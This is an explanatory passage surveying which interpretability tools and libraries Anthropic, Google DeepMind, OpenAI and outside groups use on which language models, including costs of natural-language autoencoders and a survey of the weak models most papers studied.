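Most of the work is in training and running the two models. For Gemma 3, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs to raise the score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150 at Goodfire's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting an earlier stage of training. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation takes five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer conversations.

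At Anthropic's scale, this requires good systems for reinforcement learning and text generation, which a frontier lab already has for training its models. TransformerLens and nnsight help with a comparatively easy part of the job.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's releases do not follow Anthropic's division, because the team used its own tool, Mishax, on the open-weight Gemma models.

But people who download Gemma Scope don't need Mishax. The release consists of trained networks, whose weights are arrays of numbers that software in either framework can load. Chanin and colleagues describe Neuronpedia pages for more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models, and anyone can search them in a browser.

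Anthropic's first public attribution graphs for Gemma also used transcoders from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind had trained the transcoders using an internal tool designed for JAX, and the Anthropic Fellows ran them in a PyTorch library built on TransformerLens. The two labs shared the results of expensive training without having to use the same software, although users still have to give the transcoders activations in the form used in training.

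It is easier for a lab to keep its own tools when outsiders can use its releases without them. If outsiders could have used Gemma Scope only through Mishax, Google DeepMind would have had a stronger reason to adopt a popular library or turn Mishax into one.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in 2024 to help researchers investigate the behaviour of small language models. It worked on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published years earlier. The release included a small library that OpenAI had written to run the model, with hooks built in, although TransformerLens already supported GPT-2.

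The tool's repository was updated in 2026, according to an automated listing in SourcePulse's *jacobian-lens*. The listing does not show whether OpenAI's staff still use the tool, or whether they ever used anything similar on GPT-4 or its successors. OpenAI has since studied weight-sparse transformers, models in which most weights are zero to make their circuits easier to trace. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of them. A lab that trains a model specifically for interpretability can design the model and its tools together, so this work is weak evidence of how OpenAI examines its commercial models.

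Meta's researchers have trained a type of transcoder that circuit-tracer now supports, so their work is compatible with community tools, but that doesn't establish which tools they used to produce it. Even less is public about xAI.

### Which tool ran on which model

| Work | Models | What is known about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unreleased code |
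| Jacobian lens, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Infrastructure built by an Anthropic researcher |
| NLAs, 2026 | Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's infrastructure, with no details |
| circuit-tracer | Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS | TransformerLens by default, or nnsight |
| Public Jacobian lens code | Qwen and similar models | Hugging Face's Transformers |
| Public NLAs | Qwen, Llama and Gemma | SGLang for generating the descriptions |
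| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Mishax |
| Transformer Debugger | GPT-2 | OpenAI's own library |

Only circuit-tracer clearly relies on a community interpretability library. In most of the other cases, researchers seem to have started with the software that already ran the model and added the access they needed. That software is Anthropic's own for Claude, and Transformers or SGLang for Qwen, both of which are open source but not specific to interpretability. Mishax also fits this pattern, since it patches a model's existing code. The pattern describes the evidence better than a division between closed and open models does.

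Organizations outside the labs also build their own tools. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight for several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and Chanin and colleagues thanked nnsight's developers for their support. Seven months later, Neuronpedia published its own interp-engine. Neuronpedia works with public models and is on good terms with nnsight's developers, so secrecy was not a reason for its decision.

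A lab that ran nnsight or TransformerLens on a closed model would be the most important counterexample to the claim that labs rarely use such libraries on frontier models. Published results are a poor way to find one, because papers seldom name the software that extracted the activations, and an SAE trained on activations from nnsight would look the same as one trained on activations from Garcon. The best evidence might be a bug report or contribution from a lab employee who had tried to connect a library to an unpublished model, but a careful employee wouldn't mention the model.

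When Anthropic publishes code for outsiders, it has to choose models and software they can get, so its use of Transformers and SGLang in these releases doesn't show what its staff prefer for their own experiments on open-weight models. Staff could load Qwen into Anthropic's internal system without reporting it.

Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, which publishes a great deal of interpretability research on its own closed models. Google DeepMind's best-documented work is on Gemma. The evidence therefore supports conclusions mainly about Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google DeepMind, rather than about frontier labs in general.

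### The models that most researchers study

Researchers who rely on open libraries can work only with open-weight models, and for a long time they mostly chose weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this using 184 papers from the primer by Ferrando and colleagues. For each paper, they found the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Where a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models.

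Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. By then, researchers could download the first Llama models, which scored much higher, and stronger models soon followed. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason, since a model too large for one machine requires skills and equipment that many research groups lack.

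The researchers who ran the survey built nnsight and NDIF to solve the problem it reported, so they had an interest in finding it. A small model can also be the right choice for a question about basic mechanisms, even when a larger one is available. The survey counted only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how often labs study their closed models or which tools they use.

The tools have improved greatly since the survey, and both Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute have worked with models of about a trillion parameters. The same test would give a different result now, because many models with only a few billion parameters score well above 40% on MMLU. A new survey would have to compare each model with the best one available at the time.

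These examples of what outside researchers can do may not be typical, because small models are still much more convenient. Anthropic's Fellows and their collaborators have extended circuit-tracer to models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the library's quick-start example still loads Gemma-2-2b, which runs on the free 15-gigabyte GPUs in Google Colab.
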